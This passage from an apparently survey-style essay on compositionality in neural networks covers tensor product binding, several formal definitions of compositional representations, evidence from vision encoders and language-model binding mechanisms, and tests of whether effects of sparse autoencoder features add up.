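Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a way to build structured representations out of ordinary activations. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of beloved. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is the table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum

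f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Multiplication helps because adding codes doesn't preserve which colour goes with which shape. Suppose four neurons stand for red, blue, square and circle, so that red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The codes for "red square, blue circle" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the codes for "blue square, red circle".

For the tensor product, let the colours be fillers with the codes red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and let the shapes be roles with the codes square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). Each scene is now a matrix with a row for each colour and a column for each shape:

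| Scene | Red row | Blue row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

To find the colour of the square, we multiply the matrix by the code for "square". This gives (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. Smolensky proved that such unbinding recovers every filler exactly if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent.

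The codes need not use one neuron per concept, but if the role codes overlap, multiplying by a role's code no longer gives an exact answer. Suppose the code for "circle" is (0.6, 0.8) instead. Multiplying the first scene's matrix by the code for "square" gives (1, 0.6), which is red with some blue mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the new code for "circle", gives exactly red again.

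The roles also have to be specific enough. Smolensky considers a network that stores the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" together, using the roles "first letter" and "second letter". The result is the same as storing "ad" and "cb", so the binding problem returns. Using roles such as "letter before b" fixes this.

The main drawback is size. Binding a filler vector of 100 numbers to a role vector of 100 numbers takes 10,000 numbers, and nesting the result inside another structure takes a million if the new role vector is equally long. Shorter, overlapping vectors save space but cause some mixing between fillers. With them, a network of fixed size can store ever larger structures, with errors that grow gradually. Discarding some of the products also saves space. Smolensky shows that an earlier model by Touretzky and Hinton, which stored triples of letters, amounts to a tensor product that keeps only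 N of the N³ possible products. Exact recovery is no longer guaranteed when products are discarded.

It is debatable whether tensor products meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Any filler can be combined with any role, so a network using this scheme with codes for John, Mary, lover and beloved can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required the constituents to cause the system's behaviour, and when the codes are distributed over many neurons, no separate part of the matrix corresponds to John. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's scheme among several proposed answers and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed. Smolensky thought symbols were often a useful description of the information a network processes in parallel, and did not want networks to apply symbolic rules one at a time.

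The scheme shows that vectors can support binding, but whether a particular trained network binds this way is an empirical question.

### Four definitions

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) objects that the usual principle of compositionality lets any function combine the parts, even a table that lists an arbitrary meaning for every phrase. An idiom such as "kicked the bucket" would then count as compositional, so a useful definition has to restrict the function. Unrestricted alignment maps cause the same problem for causal abstraction.

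**Additive factorisation** allows only sums. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, describe each input by its values c₁ to c_k for k concepts, such as colour and shape. The representation f factorises additively if

f(c₁, …, c_k) = u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k)

where uᵢ(cᵢ) is one vector for each value of the i-th concept. Changing red to blue must move the representation by the same amount in the same direction for every shape, so concepts cannot interact. Uselis and colleagues also prove that certain demands on generalisation force a representation into this form, but they accept that a list of concept values leaves out how attributes bind to objects.

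**Tree reconstruction error** (TRE) makes compositionality a matter of degree and lets the researcher choose how parts combine. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that we already know how each input breaks down into parts. The researcher chooses an operation ∗ for combining vectors and a distance δ, and then searches for one vector η per part so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the network's own. For a red square, the approximation is

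f̂(red, square) = η(red) ∗ η(square)

and the error over n inputs is

TRE = (1/n) × Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the breakdown of input xᵢ into parts. If ∗ is addition, a TRE of zero means that the representation factorises additively.

Andreas uses η ∗ η′ = Aη + Bη′ for scenes with two objects, because plain addition would lose the binding between attributes and objects. The matrices A and B transform the first and second parts differently. He also proves that if no two inputs share a breakdown, some operation always gives zero error, so the researcher has to restrict the operation in advance.

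As a check, Andreas measured TRE for two-word phrases in a set of word vectors, using addition to combine the words. "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "nest egg" and "lip service" some of the highest. The errors had a modest correlation, in the expected direction, with people's ratings of how compositional the phrases were (−0.34). Raw errors are also hard to compare between representations, because some representations are easier to approximate than others regardless of which parts are used. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes.

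**The complexity-based definition** does not need a list of parts. Elmoznino and colleagues start from Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Let Z be a network's representations of many inputs. They assume that the shortest program for a compositional Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each input, then translates the sentences into vectors with a function f, and finally corrects any errors. If W is the set of sentences, the compositionality of Z is

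C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The ratio divides the length of the whole program by the length of what remains once the sentences are given, namely f and the corrections. It is high when a short rule produces a wide variety of representations. With ten words and three-word sentences, an arbitrary table needs 1,000 entries, while a rule that joins one vector per word needs only ten vectors. The parts can interact, as long as the rule for their interactions is short.

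Elmoznino and colleagues tested the ratio on artificial representations whose programs they knew. The ratio rose with sentence length and fell when meanings depended on groups of words instead of single words. A popular alternative, which correlates distances between sentences with distances between their representations, was highest for a vocabulary of one word, which can express nothing. However, the new ratio is low for smoothly varying representations, which discrete symbols describe badly, and nobody can compute it exactly because there is no general way to find the shortest program.

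**Novel compositional structure** is the most recent of the four definitions, and it applies to any object that one can divide into parts. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, ask what new regularity appears when two parts are modelled together. Let x consist of the parts a and b. The best model m of an object contains the regularities worth stating in its shortest description and leaves out random detail. The new structure is

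C(a, b → x) = K(mₓ | mₐ, m_b)

The score is the amount of information needed to describe the model of the whole when the models of the parts are known. The main example is computer code. Suppose the same long block of code appears once in each of two programs. Turning it into a reusable function would not shorten either program alone, but it would shorten the two combined, so joining them reveals new structure. The score is zero if the second program only makes more use of functions that the first already needed. It is also zero if the programs are unrelated, since the combined model then contains only the functions each program already had.

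A search for strings of 128 symbols with high scores at several scales found repeated patterns that themselves contained repeated patterns. A search for the most structure of any kind found longer but less nested repeats. However, the score depends on how one divides the object, and finding the natural division is still an open problem.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows three ways to represent four objects. The sum code adds the four-neuron codes for colour and shape. The product code is the tensor product of colour and shape, written as one row. The constant code is the same for every object. The last two rows give the TRE, using Euclidean distance, when parts combine by addition and when they combine by multiplying matching entries.

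| | Sum code | Product code | Constant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| TRE, addition | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TRE, multiplication | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In any code that factorises additively, red square plus blue circle equals red circle plus blue square, because both sums contain each concept's vector once. The sum code gives (1, 1, 1, 1) on both sides, while the product code gives (1, 0, 0, 1) on one side and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the other. If a network represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects, an additive code will always confuse these two scenes, and the product code solves this binding problem by keeping the sums different. Additivity is therefore too strict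 as a general definition of compositionality, although it is convenient when only one object is present.

If parts combine by multiplication, the product code has no error. For example, red can be (1, 1, 0, 0) and square (1, 0, 1, 0), which multiply elementwise to (1, 0, 0, 0). So whether the product code counts as compositional depends on which operation the researcher chooses. The constant code scores perfectly with either operation, even though it carries no information about the object.

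The complexity-based definition gives different answers on both points. A larger example is needed, because the fixed cost of a program would swamp the cost of four short vectors. Take 10,000 objects drawn at random from ten colours and ten shapes, and give each colour and shape an arbitrary code of ten numbers, at 8 bits per number. Naming one object out of 100 takes about 6.64 bits, so the sentences take about 66,400 bits in total. The twenty codes take 1,600 bits. Ignoring fixed costs, the ratio is

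C ≈ (66,400 + 1,600) / 1,600 = 42.5

The ratio is the same whether the program joins the codes end to end or multiplies them. If each of the 100 objects had its own arbitrary vector of 100 numbers, the table would take 80,000 bits and the ratio would fall to about 1.8. The constant code gets 1, the lowest possible score, because there is no information for the sentences to carry.

The 2026 definition can disagree with the earlier ratio. For example, a list might contain ten shapes, each appearing once in red and once in blue. If the list is split by colour, each shape's code occurs once in each half, so naming the code is useful only when the halves are joined, and the score is positive. If each half instead contains every coloured shape many times, joining them adds no new structure and the score is zero, although the code is the same and its ratio under the earlier definition would be high.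 The newer score locates where structure emerges in a body of data, so it is less suitable for deciding which of two networks has the more compositional code.

TRE is the most practical of these measures for real networks, provided the researcher fixes the operation beforehand and checks that the representation distinguishes the inputs at all.

### Parts, behaviour and data

People also call behaviour compositional when a network handles new combinations of familiar things, and they call data compositional when a few factors combine in many ways. Neither guarantees that the network's representations have parts.

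In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) made simple images from two shapes, two colours and two actions on the object. The actions were moving it left or up in one task, and rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees in the other. They trained networks on four of the eight combinations and tested them on the rest. Three standard designs and one built to represent separate objects all failed on the new combinations, although the data were fully combinatorial. A network with a built-in bias that suited one of the tasks was almost perfect on that task's new combinations. Yet its last hidden layer, which was designed to be readable, did not contain reusable features for the parts. Earlier layers might contain such features, but the network's accuracy is not evidence that they do.

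The reverse also happens. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks in which a speaker described two objects to a listener with a string of characters, and he held out a third of the possible object pairs for testing. Speakers with a lower TRE tended to have a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new object pairs, but their listeners also tended to do worse overall. Many of these speakers used a trivial strategy, such as sending the same message every time. Other runs generalised about equally well despite very different TREs. In one comparison, a language with a TRE of 4.30 scored 0.61 out of 1 on new pairs, and one with a TRE of 2.96 scored 0.59.

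Even a network that does well on new inputs may generalise only narrowly. Willkomm and colleagues studied networks that receive 14 examples from a small invented language and must work out its rules. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answered 95.2% of new queries correctly. But 178 of the 200 test languages used only combinations of rule types that had occurred in training, and the network sometimes failed on a two-rule chain even when it could answer both halves. They treat benchmark accuracy as the weakest evidence of compositional ability and controlled changes to the structure of the queries as stronger evidence. The strongest evidence would be an explicit grammar recovered from the network's internal computations, which they did not attempt.

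### Parts that the network ignores

Parts that a probe can read from a representation do not explain the network's output if the network does not use them. A representation can meet any of the four definitions even when its parts go unused, because the definitions depend only on the vectors or data, not on what later layers do with the vectors.

Suppose a network must answer "yes" to red squares and "no" to everything else. One of its layers has five neurons. The first four hold the sum code from the table, and the fifth is 1 for red squares and 0 otherwise. The output depends only on the fifth, so a "yes" doesn't come from combining "red" with "square" after this layer. But a probe can read colour and shape from the first four neurons, and their TRE is zero, so someone who relied on those results could wrongly conclude that it does.

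An interchange intervention shows that this explanation is false. If the network combines colour and shape at this point, copying the values of the two shape neurons from a run on a red circle into a run on a red square should change its answer to "no". The network still answers "yes". In the later layers, "red square" functions as a single node without parts, like the ones Fodor and Pylyshyn described. An earlier layer may well have combined colour with shape to compute the fifth neuron, but showing that would require intervening on that layer.

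## Do trained networks represent their inputs compositionally?

Networks trained on images represent many concepts as nearly perpendicular parts that roughly add together. Language models can track which property belongs to which person or thing. They use several mechanisms at once to do this, one of which is unreliable in long lists. Most of this evidence comes from simple, controlled inputs. Some networks also handle new combinations well without having reusable parts.

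### What generalisation demands of an image embedding

The previous section mentioned a proof by Uselis and colleagues that certain demands on generalisation force a representation to be a sum of one vector per concept. The proof concerns image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a single activation vector called an embedding. The encoder stays fixed, and for each concept, such as colour or shape, a linear readout learns to predict the concept's value from the embedding. The readouts see only some combinations of values during training. Uselis and colleagues require three things of them:

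1. **Divisibility.** For every combination of values, there is some region of the embedding space that the readouts assign to it.
2. **Transferability.** Readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly, including the missing ones.
3. **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers k concepts with two values each, and readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard loss. It holds under either of two rules for choosing the training set. The first permits any 2^(k−1) + 1 of the 2^k combinations, which is just over half, or 513 of 1,024 for ten concepts. The second permits any set made up of a starting combination and k others that each change one concept, which is only 11 combinations for ten concepts. If the three requirements hold, the embedding factorises additively, as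 defined in the previous section. The difference uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) between the vectors for the two values of concept i is also perpendicular to the corresponding difference for any other concept, so a change of colour moves the embedding at a right angle to a change of shape. Conversely, embeddings of this form are enough for such generalisation in this setting.

A small example shows why the colour and shape directions must be perpendicular. A red square is embedded at (0, 0), a blue square at (4, 0), a red circle at (0, 2) and a blue circle at (4, 2). Gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two colours, which is the line x = 2 whichever three objects we train on. If we move both circles one unit to the right, to (1, 2) and (5, 2), each embedding is still a colour vector plus a shape vector, but the two directions are no longer perpendicular.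 Training without the blue circle now gives the boundary 2x − y = 4, while training without the blue square gives x = 3. Both boundaries classify all four objects correctly, but the first classifies an embedding at (2.5, 0) as blue and the second classifies it as red, which violates stability.

Stability is a very strict requirement because it requires identical probabilities, not just identical answers. Without it the conclusion fails, because an embedding can move within its region without changing any answer. Uselis and colleagues construct cases of perfect linear classification in which sums of concept vectors explain only about a third of the variation. They call stability an idealisation that real systems may meet only approximately, and leave approximate versions to future work. The theorem therefore does not show that every network that classifies new combinations correctly has additive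 embeddings.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that an embedding needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to classify every combination of k concepts, however many values each concept has. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions cannot separate the eight combinations of three yes-or-no concepts. The bound applies when every combination has to be readable, so it is compatible with superposition, which relies on only a few features being active at once.

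### Measurements in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close more than two dozen encoders come to this ideal. The encoders came from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. The test images varied systematically in four to seven concepts, such as the position, size and colour of a simple shape.

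The researchers estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that sums of these vectors explain. Because one dominant concept can inflate this score, they first discarded directions that don't affect the readouts and rescaled the rest. In an artificial example where the embedding held no information about the second of two concepts, R² was 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

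R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an encoder with random weights. The directions of different concepts were also close to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random encoder. Directions for the same concept had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.55.

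On all three main datasets, readouts trained on 10% of the combinations were more accurate on unseen combinations when the encoder had a higher R². This correlation across encoders does not show that additive structure causes better generalisation, because better training might improve both.

The evidence for vision embeddings suggests that their structure is partly additive, but a large share of the variation remains unexplained. The additive structure matters for the output of CLIP and SigLIP because these models classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the vector for a caption, which is a linear readout. Using captions as readouts gave the same trend. But additive structure does not solve the binding problem. "A cat on a person" and "a person on a cat" contain the same concepts, and the measurements do not test whether an embedding distinguishes them.

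### How concept directions form during training

If linear structure is only partial, how does it arise, and why does it stop short? Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, answer this for a simplified network with two yes-or-no concepts. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average representation of each kind of object can then be written as

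z = m + sS + cC + scI

where m is the overall average, S and C are the shape and colour vectors, and I is an interaction that depends on the particular combination. The difference between squares and circles is 2(S + I) for red objects and 2(S − I) for blue ones. If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two differences is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |I|² / |S|²

The shape concept is perfectly linear if α = 1, which requires the interaction to be zero. A high α is useful because a shape probe trained only on red objects then works better on blue ones.

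Yang and colleagues solved the training of a two-layer network without non-linear steps exactly. Its alignment ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in and ν_out are the same ratio measured in the raw inputs and in the training targets. Labels that simply name the shape and the colour have no interaction, so ν_out is 0 and the alignment becomes perfect. If both ratios are 0.25, it stops at 0.6. Targets for next-token prediction can contain interactions, which gives one reason to expect imperfect alignment in language models.

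The alignment can also rise above its final value and then fall. The network learns a component faster when it is strong in the inputs and targets. Shape is usually stronger than the interaction, so it grows first and α rises. Its growth then slows while the interaction keeps growing, so α falls. Smaller initial weights produce a higher peak, and with very small ones α can stay near 1 for so long that it looks permanent.

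Deeper networks end up with better alignment when the targets contain relatively less interaction than the inputs. Non-linear steps tend to weaken alignment, which Yang and colleagues proved for two common types of non-linearity in very wide two-layer networks. They tested this prediction in the language model Gemma 4 E2B by switching off the non-linear function in the block just before the activation they measured. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish, but probe transfer improved by only about one percentage point.

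The exact solutions assume symmetrical data and a final layer that is always optimal. Small image networks that did not meet these assumptions still matched the main predictions about depth and initial weights. The solutions do not describe a Transformer trained on text, so they offer a plausible explanation for imperfect alignment in language models but do not derive it.

### Circles and curves

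Some concepts do not have a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in language models. This is still compatible with additive composition, because the perpendicularity condition applies only between different concepts. The seven weekday vectors can lie on a circle, and the vector for any given day can still be one term in a sum. In the vision encoders, ordered or continuous concepts such as size often took up two dimensions and sometimes as many as four, so their values need not lie on a straight line either.

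The circle may also be less meaningful than it looks, since a smooth curve drawn through a few points is weak evidence that the network represents a continuous quantity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether points between two neighbouring days encode anything by examining how sensitive the models were to small changes around the circle and which parts of it their activations occupied. It found little evidence of meaningful intermediate states and concluded that the weekdays are better understood as seven separate spokes.

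### Good results without reusable parts

A network can reach perfect accuracy on new combinations without having compositional features. In the experiment by Dimitriadis and Samothrakis described earlier, the network that succeeded at moving objects had a final step that could only copy whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits movement left or up. The researchers traced each output pixel back to its input pixel and found that the network moved rows and columns instead of treating the object as a unit. The design in effect built in the solution to the movement task, and the same design failed on rotation.

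Training may also fail to find a compositional solution that is known to exist. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that draw a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users of the website Picbreeder had evolved such networks by repeatedly selecting the images they liked, and the evolved networks contained clear, reusable parts. Networks trained by gradient descent can draw nearly the same pictures, but with tangled, fragmented features.

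Do and colleagues scored a network by changing its weights one at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Networks scored above zero when the researchers removed neurons that duplicated others and then continued training. When they removed the same number of weights by three standard methods, the networks all scored zero, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number. The score peaked at a depth that varied by picture, and it fell quickly when the network had a few more or fewer layers.

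This is only indirect evidence about parts, because a picture can survive small damage without being made from reusable components. The experiments also covered only small networks that each draw one image, so the narrow range may not apply to large models. They do show that a network can match the output of a compositional solution without having the same internal structure.

### Learning new rules in language

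In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned the training commands often failed on new combinations of the same words. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported much better results from meta-learning for compositionality, which trains a network on many small invented languages so that it learns to infer a new language's rules from a few examples. Many people took this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

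Willkomm and colleagues tested this interpretation by retraining a Transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, with the same method. The Transformer answered 95.2% of queries in new languages correctly. The researchers then varied the length of the queries, the form of the rules and how they combine.

The Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-token inputs to 64.5% on eight-token inputs, although training had included all these lengths. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks did well when a new rule paired familiar components in an unfamiliar way, with accuracies of 95% and 89%. But when a rule had a form absent from training, such as a function word in an unusual position, accuracy was between 13% and 45%, even though the examples demonstrated the rule just as often.

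The clearest failure involved two rules, one that swaps its two arguments and one that keeps them in order. Both rules had familiar forms, and the examples showed how they combine. In languages that listed the swapping rule first, the Transformer correctly answered every query that applied it three times. It got every query that applied swap, keep and swap wrong, usually answering as if all three steps were swaps. Yet when given the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases.

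Lake and Baroni had said their method should work only for languages similar to those in training, so some of these failures were expected. The failure to combine the two rules was not, because the rules, the lengths and the language were all within the training range. The results are good evidence that these networks reuse familiar patterns instead of applying rules generally. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which this study did not test and whose training is far more varied.

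### How language models bind things together

A model that reads "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" has to record who loves what. The pairings are new in each text, so it cannot have memorised them. It could record them using tensor products, but mechanistic studies of language models have found other methods. Earlier work on short lists suggested that a model answers "Who loves pie?" by finding the position of the relevant pair, here the second, and retrieving the name from that pair.

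In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that this works poorly for longer lists. They used interchange interventions designed so that each possible mechanism would give a different answer. In one example, the base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Tim love?" The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the last-token activation from the source run into the base run, just before the model retrieved its answer.

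| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The answer is in the pair with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is wherever "pie" occurs | pie |

The reflexive mechanism, which points to the answer itself, is useful because these models process text from left to right. When the model reads "Ann loves pie", the activation for "Ann" cannot yet contain "pie", so the model cannot later answer a question about pie by searching for a matching activation at "Ann". To check that the copied activation held a pointer rather than the answer, the researchers used source texts whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after the swap, but it did when they made the swap one layer later.

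Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The rest came from the other two mechanisms or from groups near the right position. To capture this mixture, the researchers gave each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

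Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B on one task scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all the groups as equally likely.

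These swaps copy a whole activation from a real run, which avoids the danger, discussed earlier, that a learned alignment map could create the effect. But they do not show where the mechanisms lie within the activation, which later studies have tried to find out. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examined attention, in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones and gathers information from them. It found that information about order usually occupies two or three dimensions, and information about word identity nine or ten, regardless of how many entities the text contains. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small subspace divided into regions, or cells. Patching activations in this subspace changes which attribute the model predicts, according to the cell.

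There is good causal evidence that language models have reusable binding mechanisms, but it comes mainly from short texts built from templates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for the first half of the list. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied how models update their bindings, but only for a single swap between boxes with alphabetical names. None of these experiments tests how a model combines word meanings into a sentence's meaning.

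Whether a network develops symbolic mechanisms seems to depend heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026) trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". They then changed the part of the activation that should record which attribute belongs to which name, and measured how often the answer flipped to the other attribute. With varied training data, it flipped in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 23% when the vocabulary had five words, and to 44% when each word had always been either a name or an attribute in training. A simple network without attention also reached 100%, so attention is not necessary for this kind of binding.

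In a related task, networks had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new words. One experiment varied the share of training words that always played role A or always played role B. Whatever the share, the networks were almost perfect on new sequences of the kind they had trained on. But the intervention that should switch the rule worked in 98% of cases for networks trained with no such words, and almost never for networks trained with only such words. Li and Webb also found that networks with small vocabularies could move from a statistical shortcut to a reusable rule if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

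## Do the effects of internal parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

An explanation of a network's output usually lists some internal parts and gives the effect of each. This works only if a reader can tell from the separate effects what the parts do together. In the simplest case, the effects add. If one feature raises a word's score by 2 and another raises it by 1, together they raise it by 3. But later layers can also make two features reinforce, cancel or substitute for each other, in which case a list of separate effects is misleading. Addition is a good approximation for the strongest features in a single late layer. It is much worse when researchers adjust several features at once to steer a model. There is also no agreement on which parts to list.

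### From features to a graph

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs at many points in a language model and estimated how much the output would change if they removed each feature. They kept the features with the largest effects, then did the same for the connections between them. A separate run for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, treating the network as roughly linear around the actual run. They also included the part of each activation that the SAE failed to capture as a node in the circuit.

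Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt. They build it in five steps:

1. **Replace the neurons.** A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to imitate the network's feed-forward layers using a large set of features that are mostly inactive. The result is a replacement model whose parts are easier to name.
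2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** The researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the imitation and the original. They also fix the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier token, at its values from the real run. On this prompt the replacement now gives exactly the original output.
3. **Draw the edges.** The edge from feature s to a later feature t has the strength a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the weight that connects the two.
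4. **Prune.** The researchers drop nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, then group similar features and name the groups.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or boost a group in the original network and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to the input it receives, because the second step froze almost everything that could make them interact. This is true only for the one run that the graph describes. If removing a feature would change where the model attends or activate a feature that was inactive, the sum can mispredict the effect of the removal, and only the fifth step would reveal the error.

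Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excited a group of features for Texas, while features for "capital" excited a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both groups excited features that promote the word "Austin". According to the graph, the model first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas group in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt. The model then output "Sacramento".

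That is good evidence that the Texas features pass the state on to the later steps. But the graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, and the written explanation leaves out this shortcut, which ran alongside the two steps. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

Some failures follow from how the graph is built. If the error terms carry much of the influence, the graph traces much of the output back to something nobody has described. If the important step is choosing where to attend, the graph cannot explain it because the method fixed that choice in advance. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) addresses the second problem by also replacing GPT-2's attention computation, using separate features for what a token looks for and what earlier tokens offer.

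A more ambitious aim is a single graph for all prompts that could be read like a program. The weights between features seem a natural starting point because they are the same on every prompt, but they are hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features interact through a shared channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so a large weight can connect two unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues are studying this interference in a one-layer model, scoring each weight by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.

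### Testing whether effects add

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested additivity directly. They take the activation at one layer and token, pick the sixteen most active SAE features, and remove random subsets of them. The network then runs on from the altered activation. Let g(S) be the measured behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right word, when the set S of features remains. An additive model predicts

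a(S) = c + the sum of θᵢ over all features i in S

with a constant c and one effect θᵢ per feature, chosen to fit as well as possible. The additivity residual is

R = mean of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

It is the share of the variation in behaviour that adding up the separate effects cannot explain. It ranges from 0, when the sum explains all of the variation, to 1, when it explains none. The table shows the calculation for two features, with all four subsets equally likely.

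| Relation between the features | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| They cancel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both features are needed, the mean response is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. The best additive prediction is −1/4 with neither feature, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both. It is off by 1/4 in every case, so the mean squared error is 1/16, which is 1/3 of the variance.

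The same table shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. When both features are needed, removing either one from the full set lowers the output by 1, and the two drops add to 2, although the pair contributes only 1. When either feature is enough, removing just one doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them separately would leave both out of the explanation.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) revisited the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small must choose the correct name from two. Copying the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) from a run with the original names into a run with different names restored 102% of the preference for the correct name. Two other heads also had positive effects and a fourth had a strong negative one, so these percentages are not shares of a whole.

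Munigety also found SAE features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts when fifteen of them were removed together. The fifteen explained only 31% of the variation in the activation, so the rest presumably carried enough information for the model to choose the right name. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects, so explaining the model's answers by those features would identify only minor causes.

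### How nearly additive SAE features are

Ma and colleagues tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks, including copying, subject-verb agreement and recalling facts, for a total of 18 model-task combinations. For each prompt they measured 384 subsets, fitted the additive model to 256 of them, and tested it on the other 128.

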